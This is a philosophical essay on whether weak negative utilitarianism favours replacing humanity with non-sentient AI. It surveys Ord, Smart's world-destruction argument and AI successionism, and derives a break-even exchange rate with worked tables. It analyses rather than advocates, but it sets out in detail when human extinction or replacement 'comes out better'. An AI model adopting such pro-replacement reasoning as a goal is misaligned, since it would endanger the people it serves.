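# Would a weak negative utilitarian prefer non-sentient AI successors to humanity?

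## The claim and where it comes from

Non-sentient succession is the replacement of humanity by AI systems that have no experiences. Suppose such systems take over every task people now do, and eventually no humans remain. The systems run power stations, prove theorems, plan centuries ahead and build on other planets, but they feel no pleasure or pain. What should someone who cares about both happiness and suffering, but gives suffering more weight, think of this outcome?

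Happiness here means any experience that is good for the one who has it, from mild contentment to joy, and suffering means any experience that is bad for the one who has it, from discomfort to agony. Classical utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, with equal weight on both. Weak negative utilitarianism, which some writers prefer to call "negative-leaning", gives a unit of suffering more weight than a unit of happiness, but still allows enough happiness to outweigh any suffering.

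A weak negative utilitarian gives happiness some weight but minds suffering more than she values happiness. Replacing humanity with non-sentient AI would end all human suffering, but it would also end all human happiness, and people would probably suffer while it happened. A simple argument concludes from the lost happiness and the suffering during the transition that anyone who gives happiness any weight should count replacement as a loss. This argument leaves out the suffering that replacement would end.

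### Four grades of negative utilitarianism

Weak negative utilitarianism belongs to a family of views, and most of what philosophers have written about the family concerns its stricter members. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), an essay against all of them, sorts them into four grades:

- Absolute negative utilitarianism: only suffering counts.
- Lexical negative utilitarianism: happiness counts as well, but no amount of it, however great, outweighs any suffering, however small.
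- Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism: both count, but there is some amount of suffering that no happiness outweighs.
- Weak negative utilitarianism: both count, suffering counts more, and an exchange rate (or perhaps a more complicated function) fixes how much happiness outweighs a given amount of suffering.

The question concerns only weak negative utilitarianism. On the absolute and lexical views, happiness can never make up for suffering, so a world without feeling is better than any human future that contains more suffering than the replacement itself would cause. On the lexical threshold view, happiness cannot make up for suffering that passes the threshold. A weak negative utilitarian always has to weigh happiness against suffering before deciding which outcome is better.

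Ord distinguishes these four from what he calls strong practically-negative utilitarianism. Its holders are classical utilitarians, who give suffering and happiness equal weight but believe as a matter of fact that suffering outweighs happiness in all or most human lives. They too might prefer an empty world. Two people can therefore agree about replacement while one relies on a judgement of value and the other on an estimate of how lives actually go, though a weak negative utilitarian needs both to reach that view.

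### Popper's remark and Smart's weapon

Negative utilitarianism goes back to some remarks in Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which Ord quotes. Popper denied that suffering and happiness are morally symmetrical. He wrote that human suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway. He rejected treating pain as negative pleasure on a single continuous scale, and wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", least of all one person's pain by another person's pleasure. In place of the greatest happiness, he proposed the least avoidable suffering for all. Taken literally, his claim about outweighing is stricter than weak negative utilitarianism, which allows pleasure to outweigh pain.

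R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) gave the view its name and its best-known counterexample. A ruler controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If morality requires minimising suffering, the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought that we should call the act wicked, and he counted this against the theory. He added that the theory might also permit somewhat painful killing, because the toothache and illness ahead of a person will usually far outweigh the brief misery of a stabbing. According to Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019), the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made a similar argument in 1955. Hedenius aimed it at his own theory, which held that goods cannot counterbalance some evils.

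Popper had placed the reduction of suffering beside two other principles, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Smart considered the defence that a person who blows up the world might violate these by being intolerant or a tyrant. He answered that the two principles must themselves be justified by their effects. Even a benevolent tyranny leads to misery in the long run, but after the weapon has gone off there is no long run to worry about. According to Ord, Popper supposed that Smart's conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were the criterion of right action, but he had meant it only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, similarly wrote in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that charity should keep readers from treating Popper as a negative utilitarian in R. N. Smart's sense.

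Ord says that this largely ended the academic debate, which is a little too strong. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, examined several ways of specifying the priority of pain over pleasure. He found none of them satisfactory as a basis for a theory of benevolence, but thought two versions based on preferences instead of feelings deserved further study. Six years after Ord's essay, Knutsson argued that classical utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable to arguments like Smart's, since it too can favour killing everyone if happier beings would replace them.

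Smart argued that a utilitarian can explain why using the weapon would be wicked by pointing to the "positive enjoyments and happiness" likely in many of the lives destroyed. The claim that a weak negative utilitarian would mourn humanity's replacement relies on the same argument. But Smart made it on behalf of positive utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise happiness, and he didn't estimate how the enjoyments compare with the suffering in the same lives. The argument depends on that comparison, as his brother J. J. C. Smart later made clear. In a passage that Knutsson quotes, he wrote that a classical utilitarian could be a benevolent world exploder only by being a pessimist like Schopenhauer, who thought that sentient beings are for the most part more miserable than happy. Knutsson replies that much less pessimism is needed, because the sum includes everyone who will ever live,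 not just those alive now. A weak negative utilitarian needs even less pessimism, because she can believe that happiness exceeds suffering in most lives and still favour the empty world if she thinks the margin is too small for the weight she puts on suffering.

### Why the successors count for zero

In terms of welfare, replacing humanity with non-sentient AI is close to using Smart's weapon, although the weapon leaves nobody behind and the AI successors might leave a busy and expanding civilisation. To judge an outcome, a utilitarian of either kind adds up the happiness and the suffering in it, multiplies the suffering by its weight, and subtracts the result from the happiness. A system without experiences adds nothing to either total, so it contributes zero whatever weight suffering has, and so do a trillion such systems. Their theorems and cities affect the sum only if they change how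 some being feels, and after the replacement no humans are left to feel anything.

Zero is a neutral score. After weighting, it is worse than a future where happiness exceeds suffering and better than one where suffering exceeds happiness. In the second case, replacement "comes out better" only by comparison, which does not make a world of unfeeling machines a good thing to aim at.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process with its fear, pain and early death, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. Torres uses the distinction to sort views about extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, everything bad about extinction lies in the process, so a voluntary and painless end would not be bad at all. On further-loss views, the condition afterwards is also bad, for instance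 because happy generations never come to exist. Pro-extinctionists hold that the condition afterwards is better than humanity's continuation, though nearly all of them condemn a violent route to it. Torres applies all three to a case in which an artificial superintelligence with no moral value of its own ends the human species, which is very close to non-sentient succession.

Weak negative utilitarianism has no fixed place among the three groups. Someone who holds it will side with the further-loss theorists if the human future is good even after suffering is given extra weight, and will rank Being Extinct above continued existence if it is not. Either way, she will not count every loss that Torres lists. Further-loss theorists also mourn works of art, an unfinished science, or the disappearance of the only creatures known to act for moral reasons. For a utilitarian who counts only happiness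 and suffering, these things matter through the feelings they produce. Similarly, death deprives the person who dies of future happiness and spares them future suffering, but on this view dying early is not an additional harm to them.

Replacement by non-sentient AI is not quite equivalent to extinction, because AI systems that remain on Earth could make life better or worse for animals. The successors add zero to the sum only because we stipulate that they are non-sentient. Whether real AI systems could have experiences is an open question. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay on utilitarianism in AI companies, reports emerging evidence that models behave as if they felt pain and pleasure, but concedes that there is no conclusive proof. If the successors did feel, their happiness and suffering would count like anyone else's.

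### Who defends replacement, and what they assume about feeling

The idea that AI should succeed humanity has had defenders in the technology industry for at least a decade. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) recounts a press report of a 2015 quarrel in which Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. By 2026 the position was called successionism. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a gathering of its supporters attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy.

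Successionists disagree about what makes the successors worth having, and AI Frontiers distinguishes two strands. Utilitarian successionists want the greatest total wellbeing. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than people do, and could exist in far greater numbers, a utilitarian might give them the resources that now support human lives. This argument requires the successors to be sentient. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö assumes they are in a passage that Knutsson translates, where each light in the night sky is "a blissful robot". The cosmologist Martin Rees seems to set the same condition, judging by the subtitle of his interview in The Trajectory's series on "worthy successors", *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

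Accelerationists, the other strand, want more intelligence, complexity and energy use in the universe. None of these aims requires anyone to feel anything. AI Frontiers quotes Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist, who calls attachment to the human form counter-productive for anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe. It also quotes Rich Sutton, a Turing Award winner, who said he would accept human extinction if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. In the same essay, Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10 per cent of people working in AI are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because AI will be fitter for survival. These figures call for caution because they are one person's estimates, in an essay written to warn against utilitarians. It is also unclear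 whether "morally superior" successors would feel anything or would only behave better than people do.

Other public statements are vaguer still. On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people. The post does not mention experience. A year earlier, the investor Peter Thiel hesitated at length when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. According to *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025), he eventually said that it should survive, then described a radical transformation of human beings into immortal ones.

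Thiel's hope fits a different kind of succession. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the new label obscures a larger group, who reject autonomous AI successors and want posthumans to develop from present people, by merging with machines or copying minds into computers. Torres thinks ordinary humans would die out in that future too. But its supporters expect to be there and enjoy it, so they also assume that the successors would be sentient.

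Other proposals concern control. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently and thought this much better than everyone's death. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected any such "handover" of society in a post that Common Dreams covered in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. People would keep living under a handover, with their happiness and suffering, so it is not succession in the sense used above.

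The most explicit welfare argument for replacement therefore does not apply to non-sentient successors, because it depends on an increase in happiness and they would have none. The only welfare reason left for replacing humanity with them is that suffering would end, a reason to which a weak negative utilitarian gives extra weight. This reason already has some currency in the debate. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* lists a dark view of the human condition among the ideas that make replacement seem less tragic.

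### The claim to be tested

The full claim is that human lives are net positive, the transition would itself cause suffering, and weak negative utilitarians give happiness some positive weight, so they must count non-sentient succession as a loss. The transition suffering includes only what the replacement adds to the suffering people would have had anyway in the same period.

Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding come close to this in their introduction to suffering-focused ethics. They write that various views that grant the existence of positive welfare can favour a being's continued existence for its own sake, because of the welfare it would enjoy in the rest of its life. They are discussing the death of an individual, whereas the claim about AI successors is that such views must, not just can, favour continued existence for humanity as a whole.

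With that extension, the claim depends heavily on what "net positive" means. A life may contain more happiness than suffering and still score below zero once suffering counts double or triple, so the term needs to be defined as either before or after the extra weight is applied. If it means after weighting, for the human future as a whole, the claim is close to a tautology. If it means before weighting, the claim holds only while the weight stays under a limit that depends on how happy the lives are, how long the future lasts and how bad the transition is. Ord observes that people who hold weak negative utilitarianism tend to think the average human life has negative value. If he is right, many of the people the claim is about would reject its first premise.

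In the paper on superintelligence, Torres endorses the view that suffering counts for more than happiness and leans towards pessimism about how human life actually goes, while admitting that this could be wrong. Torres still thinks an extinction caused by AI would be horrific and should be prevented, mainly because of the suffering and early deaths it would bring to the people alive at the time.

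## The condition under which replacement comes out better

To compare non-sentient succession with humanity's continuation, a weak negative utilitarian needs to know how much happiness and suffering the replacement would prevent, how much suffering it would cause, and how much extra weight suffering deserves. The amounts of happiness and suffering determine an exact threshold for that weight, above which replacement is the better outcome.

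### Deriving the break-even rate

Let H be the happiness people would feel if humanity continued but would miss out on if AI systems replaced it. Let S be the suffering they would have if humanity continued but would escape under replacement. Let T be the transition suffering, which the replacement adds to what people would have suffered anyway.

What happens in both futures does not affect which is better. We can therefore ignore past happiness and suffering, as well as the ordinary pleasures and pains of people still living while the AI systems take over. If the transition spoils some of those pleasures, the lost happiness counts toward H.

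The exchange rate, k, is the number of units of happiness it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering. Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995), in *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, express the same idea with two weights. They multiply suffering by α and happiness by a smaller number β, both greater than zero, and rank outcomes by the sum. Only the ratio between the weights affects the ranking, so weighting suffering at 6 and happiness at 2 gives the same ranking as weighting them at 3 and 1. We can therefore set the weight on happiness to 1 and write k for α/β.

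The condition follows in five steps:

1. If humanity continues, the future is worth H − kS.
2. If AI systems replace humanity, the future is worth −kT, because only the transition suffering remains.
3. Replacement is better when −kT is greater than H − kS.
4. Adding kS to both sides gives k(S − T) > H.
5. If S is greater than T, dividing by S − T gives k > H/(S − T).

The break-even rate is therefore k* = H/(S − T). S − T is the net suffering that replacement removes, so k* is the number of units of happiness lost for each unit of suffering removed. A person whose exchange rate is higher than k* will prefer replacement.

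The last step works only if S is greater than T. If they are equal, replacement destroys happiness without reducing total suffering, so it is worse at every exchange rate. If T is greater than S, replacement increases total suffering, and raising k makes it worse. Dividing H by S − T would then give a negative number, which can't be anyone's exchange rate.

### A worked example

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the human future would contain 80 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and the transition would cause 4 units of suffering. The break-even rate is then 80/(20 − 4) = 5.

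| Exchange rate k | Continuation (80 − 20k) | Replacement (−4k) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | −4 | Continuation |
| 3 | 20 | −12 | Continuation |
| 5 | −20 | −20 | Tie |
| 10 | −120 | −40 | Replacement |

The value of continuation falls to zero at k = 4, but replacement does not become better until k passes 5. At k = 4.5, for instance, continuation is worth −10 and replacement −18. A person with that exchange rate thinks the happiness in the human future would not make up for the suffering, but she should still oppose replacing humanity because the transition would be worse.

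If the transition were painless, this gap would disappear and the break-even rate would be H/S, the ratio of happiness to suffering in the human future. Althaus makes nearly the same comparison in *Descriptive population ethics and its relevance for cause prioritization* to choose between reducing extinction risk and improving the quality of the future. A person's N-ratio is the weight they put on bad things relative to good ones, and their E-ratio is the amount of good they expect for each unit of bad. The further the E-ratio exceeds the N-ratio, the more reason the person has to protect humanity's survival. For a utilitarian, the N-ratio is k and the E-ratio is H/S, which is 4 in the example.

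Transition suffering raises the break-even rate above H/S, and the increase is larger when T is larger relative to S. If T is one hundredth of S, the rate in the example rises only from 4 to about 4.04. If T is half of S, the rate doubles to 8, and if T is nine tenths of S, it reaches 40. When T is close to S, replacement can therefore come out worse at almost any exchange rate.

### Two readings of "net positive"

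The claim that replacement must be a loss assumes that human lives are net positive. Ord writes that the average life has a fair amount of positive wellbeing, and adds in parentheses that it also has net positive moral value, for readers who think the two are different. For a weak negative utilitarian, they can be very different. For the human future as a whole, "net positive" could mean that H exceeds S, with no extra weight on suffering, or that H exceeds kS, with the extra weight included.

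If the premise means that continuation has positive value after weighting, the conclusion follows whether or not the transition would hurt anyone, because replacement is worth zero at best. But the argument then establishes very little, because anyone who suspects that replacement might be better already doubts that H exceeds kS. The premise is also stronger than it has to be, since in the example replacement is still a loss at k = 4.5, where the premise is false.

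If the premise means positive before weighting, it is easier to accept, but the conclusion no longer follows. When H exceeds S, k* is greater than 1, since S − T cannot be larger than S. A classical utilitarian, whose exchange rate is exactly 1, therefore counts replacement as a loss. A weak negative utilitarian has a higher rate, and if T is less than S, some finite rate is high enough to reverse the verdict. The rate may not have to be very high. With 55 units of happiness, 45 of suffering and the same 4 units of transition suffering, k* is only about 1.34.

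Contestabile (2022) reports in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* that global survey data show a slight surplus of happiness, which becomes a deficit once suffering counts double. More measurement alone cannot settle whether happiness outweighs suffering. Southan points out, in a summary of Mogensen's paper *The weight of suffering*, that someone who knew exactly how much of each a future would contain would still have to decide how to weigh them against each other.

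### What a positive weight on happiness proves

The simpler version of the claim omits the premise about net positive lives and relies only on the positive weight that weak negative utilitarians give to happiness. That weight can be too small to make replacement worse. Suppose someone gives happiness a tenth of the weight of suffering (k = 10). In the example, she counts the 80 units of lost happiness as equivalent to 8 units of suffering. Replacement also spares people 20 units of suffering and inflicts 4, a net reduction of 16, so she finds replacement better. She would find it worse only if she gave happiness more than a fifth of the weight of suffering.

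If happiness has any positive weight, then some amount of it would make replacement a loss, however high the exchange rate. Rearranging the condition shows that H must exceed k(S − T). With S and T as before, a person whose exchange rate is 10 needs the human future to contain more than 160 units of happiness, and a person whose rate is 1,000 needs more than 16,000. A positive weight doesn't show that the future we actually face is that happy.

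Arrhenius and Bykvist explain why such an amount always exists. If each unit of happiness adds the same positive value, enough units will outweigh any given loss. They regard this as a defect of fixed-weight views. In one of their cases, a scientist ruins the life of an experimental subject to develop a cure for the common cold, and a fixed-weight view implies that this is justified if the cure helps enough people. The fixed weights that let a weak negative utilitarian defend a very happy humanity therefore also commit her to trade-offs that many people find repugnant.

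### Equal weight and unlimited weight

At k = 1 the condition becomes S − T > H, so a classical utilitarian should prefer replacement only if suffering in the human future exceeds happiness by more than the suffering the transition would add. If the transition causes any suffering, a negative total for the human future is therefore not enough. A future with 48 units of happiness and 50 of suffering totals −2, which is still better than a replacement that adds 4 units of suffering. If the human future contained 60 units of suffering instead, it would total −12 and replacement would be better. The break-even rate would then be below 1, so every weak negative utilitarian would also prefer replacement.

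As k grows without bound, the amount of happiness matters less and the verdict depends more on whether S is greater than T. R. N. Smart's weapon is painless, so T is zero and any suffering in the human future gives a finite break-even rate.

That rate may be enormous, though. Arrhenius and Bykvist imagine an old man who will feel a slight pain from his worn-out heart in the last minute of his life, while everyone else goes on to a future of great pleasure. They set his pain at 0.1 units and each other person's future happiness at 20. A view that always puts the worst-off person first recommends painlessly eliminating humanity to spare him that pain. With a fixed exchange rate, k* is 200 if there is one other person and 200 million if there are a million. A weak negative utilitarian could reach the same verdict only with a rate above k*, and adding enough happy people would always reverse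 it.

If S and T are equal, the lost happiness makes replacement worse, however large k becomes. In that case, the limit matches the lexical view, on which happiness can break ties, and not the absolute view.

### What the formula simplifies

The calculation uses one exchange rate for all suffering, but weak negative utilitarians need not. In *What Is the Difference Between Weak Negative and Non-Negative Ethical Views?*, Knutsson (2016) describes views on which each further unit of suffering that a person feels at a given moment is worse than the one before, while each further unit of happiness adds less. On such a view, intense suffering has a higher exchange rate than mild suffering, so we have to weigh the suffering that replacement prevents and the suffering it causes separately before comparing them.

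Giving more weight to severe suffering can change the result. At a uniform rate of 6, continuation in the example is worth −40 and replacement −24, so replacement is better. But suppose the transition consists of terror and violent death, which count at 12, while the ordinary suffering of human life still counts at 6. Replacement is then worth −48, and continuation is better. The weighting can also favor replacement, if the human future contains torture and the transition brings only mild distress.

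The result also depends on whether the extra weight applies to moments or to whole lives, a distinction Arrhenius and Bykvist make. Suppose a painless replacement would prevent ten lives, each with 8 units of happiness and 2 of suffering. If we weight moments, H is 80, S is 20 and k* is 4. If we weight lives, each life totals +6. No life is bad overall, so nothing gets extra weight, and no exchange rate favours replacement. The two methods agree only if the suffering is concentrated in separate lives, for instance if eight people each have 10 units of happiness and two each have 10 of suffering. The formula derived here weights moments, since it treats happiness and suffering as experiences.

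Finally, the formula compares only two futures, but on the utilitarian definitions in Knutsson's paper on world destruction, an act is right only if no available alternative would have a better result. Suppose people could halve the suffering in the human future without losing any happiness. At k = 10, that reformed future would be worth −20, compared with −40 for replacement and −120 for continuing unchanged. Someone with this exchange rate should prefer reform to replacement, and replacement to continuing unchanged.

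### What remains to be estimated

Doubling H, S and T together leaves k* unchanged, so we don't need to know the absolute amount of happiness or suffering in the human future. The ratios H/S and T/S are enough, together with a value for k. Several inputs go into them:

- **The exchange rate.** We need to know which values of k people accept or defend, and whether a number of this kind has a clear meaning.
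- **The balance of happiness and suffering in human lives.** This gives H/S. It depends partly on the neutral point, the score at which a life or a moment is neither good nor bad.
- **The transition suffering.** It could be anything from zero, if the transition is painless, to more than the suffering that replacement would prevent.
- **The length of the human future.** A longer future adds to both H and S but need not add to T.
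- **The beings that count.** If replacement would also change how animals live, their happiness and suffering belong in the calculation.

The estimates of k and H/S must use the same units. If we measured happiness in units half as large, H would double, but so would the number of units needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering, so the verdict would stay the same. An exchange rate from one study and a ratio of happiness to suffering from another may not share a scale, so comparing them directly could give the wrong answer.

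Since nobody knows how the human future will go, H, S and T have to be expected amounts, which are averages over the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. We should calculate the break-even rate from these averages. Suppose that two futures are equally likely, one with 150 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, the other with 10 of happiness and 30 of suffering, and that the transition would cause 4 units of suffering in either case. The expected amounts are again 80, 20 and 4, so k* is 5. If we instead calculated a rate for each future, we would get 25 and about 0.38, which average nearly 13. A person with an exchange rate of 8 who relied on that average would wrongly conclude that replacement was worse than continuation. At her exchange rate, continuation has an expected value of −80 and replacement −32.

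## What it means to give suffering more weight

The break-even rate is an amount of happiness divided by an amount of suffering, so it is meaningful only if we measure both in the same unit. No such unit is in common use. People can say that one headache is worse than another, or that this summer was happier than the last. But it is much harder to say what makes an hour of grief equal in size to an hour of joy. Without an answer, "three units of happiness for one of suffering" has no definite meaning.

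### One scale for both

For this reason, Ord argues, weak negative utilitarianism appears to be incoherent. A graph of the view would run from suffering on the left to happiness on the right, with moral value on the vertical axis and a steeper line on the suffering side. Ord asks what the horizontal axis measures. Happiness might have one consistent scale and suffering another, but we can compare the slopes only if a single scale covers both. He can think of two:

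- **Moral value.** One unit of happiness is the amount that is as good, morally, as one unit of suffering is bad. Such units count equally by definition, so k is 1 and the view turns into classical utilitarianism.
- **Contribution to well-being.** One unit of happiness is the amount that improves a person's life by as much as one unit of suffering worsens it. Here k can exceed 1, because someone can hold that making a life worse matters more than making it better by the same amount.

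Ord concludes that only the second version is coherent, and then objects that it condemns trade-offs which benefit the people who make them.

Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians have the same problem. To claim that a unit of happiness counts as much as a unit of suffering, or half as much, one must know when the two units are equal. If happiness and suffering had separate scales, nobody could draw the classical utilitarian's straight line either. Ord could answer that classical utilitarians may use moral value as their scale without contradicting themselves. But then their equal weights are a convention, and they still have to judge which actual joys match which griefs, and a weak negative utilitarian may disagree with those judgments.

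Contestabile's review of Ord's essay argues more briefly that people constantly accept some suffering for the sake of some happiness, so the two must be comparable, and their scales meet at zero. These trade-offs show that people can rank combinations of suffering and happiness, but not that the ranking measures anything apart from what people prefer.

A third candidate for the scale, which Ord does not list, is an experience's intensity multiplied by its duration. Intensity looks like a psychological fact, which people could in principle establish before deciding how much it matters. Knutsson mentions one possible unit, the smallest difference a person can notice. This idea goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881, and Tännsjö later developed it. Another possible method is to ask people to match sensations of different kinds, as psychologists do with the loudness of a sound and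 the sweetness of a taste. Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, suggests that the same method might match a pleasure with a pain, at least for a single person.

Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, defends such comparisons with two points from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. We readily understand what it means to say that the pain of torture is more intense than the pleasure of eating a jelly bean. Pleasures and pains of similar intensity also seem to take up similar amounts of our attention, until a severe enough pain takes up all of it. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* gives an everyday example, in which a person enjoys four slices of bread, feels neutral about two more, and finds it painful to keep eating past the seventh. These examples make rough comparisons believable, but they are far too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 2 from a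 rate of 3.

### The doubt about intensity

James Griffin doubted in 1979 that such comparisons are value-free. In a passage that Knutsson quotes, he suggested that judging some happiness and some unhappiness to be equal in amount may often be the same as being indifferent to having both together. In 2010, Hurka attributed a stronger version to an imagined objector, who says that calling a pain more intense than a pleasure is merely calling it more evil than the pleasure is good, and that no independent psychological fact makes it so. Knutsson essentially agrees with this objector.

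Woodard's attempt to make such a comparison shows how hard it is. He imagines a warm bath whose pleasure is as intense as the pain of a certain degree of cold, and asks whether half an hour of each would leave his life better, worse or unchanged. He can't answer confidently. Where he leans towards an answer, he suspects that his judgement of how much pleasure and pain there is already reflects a judgement of their value.

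The difficulty remains when people rate experiences on a scale. Suppose a psychologist asks people to score experiences from −10, the worst pain imaginable, to +10, the best pleasure imaginable. Mathison points out that the two ends probably differ in intensity, because the worst pains seem to exceed any pleasure humans can feel. If the pain at −10 is really three times as intense as the pleasure at +10, a person who wants three of those pleasures to make up for one of those pains seems to have an exchange rate of 3. But measured by intensity, her rate is 1, so she gives suffering no extra weight.

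### What is left of the exchange rate

If Griffin and the objector are right, two people can disagree about how much suffering the same lives contain without either making a factual mistake. Knutsson imagines someone who judges the misery of a depressed person about to commit suicide to be as great as the joy of a researcher who makes the discovery she has worked towards all her life. Another person thinks the joy is much smaller, and that only a heroin rush, or some happiness no human has ever felt, would match the misery. Both can say that equal amounts of happiness and suffering count equally. On this account, calling someone "weak negative" means only that they tend to judge suffering as more severe than other people do.

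This change doesn't affect the verdict on replacement. In the earlier example, the future contains 80 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and the transition to replacement adds 4 units of suffering. Someone with an exchange rate of 6 values continuation at −40 and replacement at −24. Another person might weigh happiness and suffering equally but judge all of this suffering to be six times as severe. She counts 120 units of suffering under continuation and 24 in the transition, and reaches the same two totals. Suffering affects the totals only through the product of its weight and its amount, so raising either one sixfold has the same effect.

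If amounts of happiness and suffering don't exist apart from someone's values, k = 1 also loses its special status, since a rate of 1 no longer identifies the classical utilitarian. The premise that human lives are net positive before weighting must then be replaced with the premise that they are positive after weighting, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

A person who minds suffering a great deal may also count that concern twice. She may see 60 units of suffering in a future when a less troubled observer would see 20 in the same future. If she then applies an exchange rate of 3, she gives suffering nine times the weight the other observer would, when she meant to give it three times.

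A more modest exchange rate, between specified experiences, avoids these problems. Someone who would accept one day of a particular illness in return for ten days of a particular holiday, but not for nine, has a rate between the two, whatever the right unit for happiness and suffering may be. Surveys of people's exchange rates come closest to this when they describe the experiences concretely. To apply such a rate to humanity's future, we would have to express the happiness and suffering in that future in terms of days like these.

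### Moments or whole lives

Even with a common scale, we need to know what k multiplies before we can reach a verdict. Knutsson separates two steps. The first goes from happiness and suffering to how well a person's life goes for that person, and the second goes from there to how good the world is. Suffering can get extra weight at either step. Mathison defends adding it at the first, arguing that pain is worse for the person who feels it than an equally intense pleasure is good. "Weak Lifetime Negative Utilitarianism", which Johan Gustafsson defines in a passage quoted in Contestabile's review, adds it at the second. This view gives happiness and suffering equal weight within a life, then multiplies the life's total by a constant greater than 1 only if that total is negative.

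Suppose the human future consists of 100 people and replacement is painless. Ninety-five of them each have 80 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and the other five each have 20 of happiness and 80 of suffering.

| What gets the extra weight | Happiness counted | Suffering counted | Break-even rate k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every moment of suffering | 7,700 | 2,300 | about 3.3 |
| Only lives that are negative on balance | 5,700 | 300 | 19 |

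In the first row, we add up all the happiness and all the suffering. In the second, we first subtract suffering from happiness within each life, which leaves 95 lives at +60 and five at −60. A person with an exchange rate of 10 would value this future at −15,300 if she weights moments and at +2,700 if she weights lives. She would therefore prefer replacement only on the first reading of her view.

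The gap arises because subtracting within lives removes the same amount, here 2,000 units, from both total happiness and total suffering. Taking equal amounts from two unequal numbers moves their ratio further from 1. When happiness exceeds suffering overall, the break-even rate therefore rises. When suffering exceeds happiness, the rate falls, but it was already below 1, so every weak negative utilitarian already preferred a painless replacement. Switching from moments to lives can therefore change a weak negative utilitarian's preference from replacement to humanity's continuation, but not the reverse. Subtracting within days or years would usually give a rate between the two.

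On the whole-life view, the weight of transition suffering depends on who bears it. Suppose the 100 people are all yet to be born, and the transition causes 200 units of suffering to people now alive but changes nothing else for them. If we weight moments, the break-even rate rises from about 3.3 to about 3.7. If we weight lives, and the lives of those who suffer remain good on balance, the 200 units count only once and the rate rises from 19 to about 19.7. If their lives were already negative, the same 200 units count k times and the rate rises to 57. Past happiness drops out of the calculation when we weight moments, but it matters when we weight lives because it affects which lives get the extra weight.

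Most philosophers who defend giving suffering extra weight seem to have experiences in mind. By Woodard's account, Jamie Mayerfeld, who wrote a 1999 book on suffering and moral responsibility, gives priority to ill-being itself, even when the person who suffers has a good life overall. Hurka compares a pleasure with a pain of equal intensity, and these are also experiences. Arrhenius and Bykvist set out two versions, one that gives suffering extra weight within a life and one that does so only between people. In a review, Contestabile rejects the first because it overrides people's own judgements about what their suffering was worth, and adopts the second. The result is close to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

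Some evidence suggests that many people treat trade-offs within a life differently from trade-offs between lives. Mathison describes a case from Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve in which a healthy young woman learns that she will soon develop one of two impairments, with an even chance of each. One would make it hard for her to walk more than two kilometres, and the other would keep her in bed most of the time. Before she knows which she will have, she must choose between a treatment that would cure the mild impairment and one that would slightly ease the severe one. In surveys, people are generally indifferent between the treatments. But when different people have the two impairments, respondents would rather treat one severe case than a few hundred mild ones. These answers fit extra weight between lives better than extra weight within them. They only weakly support the whole-life version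 of k, though, because respondents were asked whom to help, and a person with a severe impairment may still have a life that is good on balance.

### Weights that rise with intensity

A constant exchange rate implies that relieving one unit of suffering matters as much for someone with an itch as for someone in agony, and that each further unit of improvement suddenly matters less once the person reaches zero. Woodard finds this drop puzzling. It would make some sense if zero were the point at which a person has enough, but few people would call a life without happiness enough. He thinks a weight that grows with the severity of the suffering, like the one Knutsson describes, may be more plausible.

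Mayerfeld holds a view of this kind. According to Mathison, he thinks the moral importance of pain increases faster than its intensity. Suppose a future contains 8,400 units of happiness, 2,000 hours of mild suffering at intensity 1, and 10 hours of agony at intensity 10.

| How badness grows with intensity | Mild suffering | Agony | Total | Agony's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 2,000 | 100 | 2,100 | 5% |
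| As the square | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 33% |
| As the cube | 2,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 83% |

If replacement is painless, it comes out better only in the last row, where suffering outweighs the 8,400 units of happiness. Without the ten hours of agony, which make up half of one per cent of the time spent suffering, continuation is better even there. With a constant exchange rate of 5, by contrast, replacement is better with or without the agony. The more steeply the weight rises, the less a person's verdict depends on how most people feel on most days, and the more it depends on how many hours of torture, burns or untreated pain the future holds, which is hard to estimate from averages.

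If Mathison is right that the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures, the imbalance is even larger.

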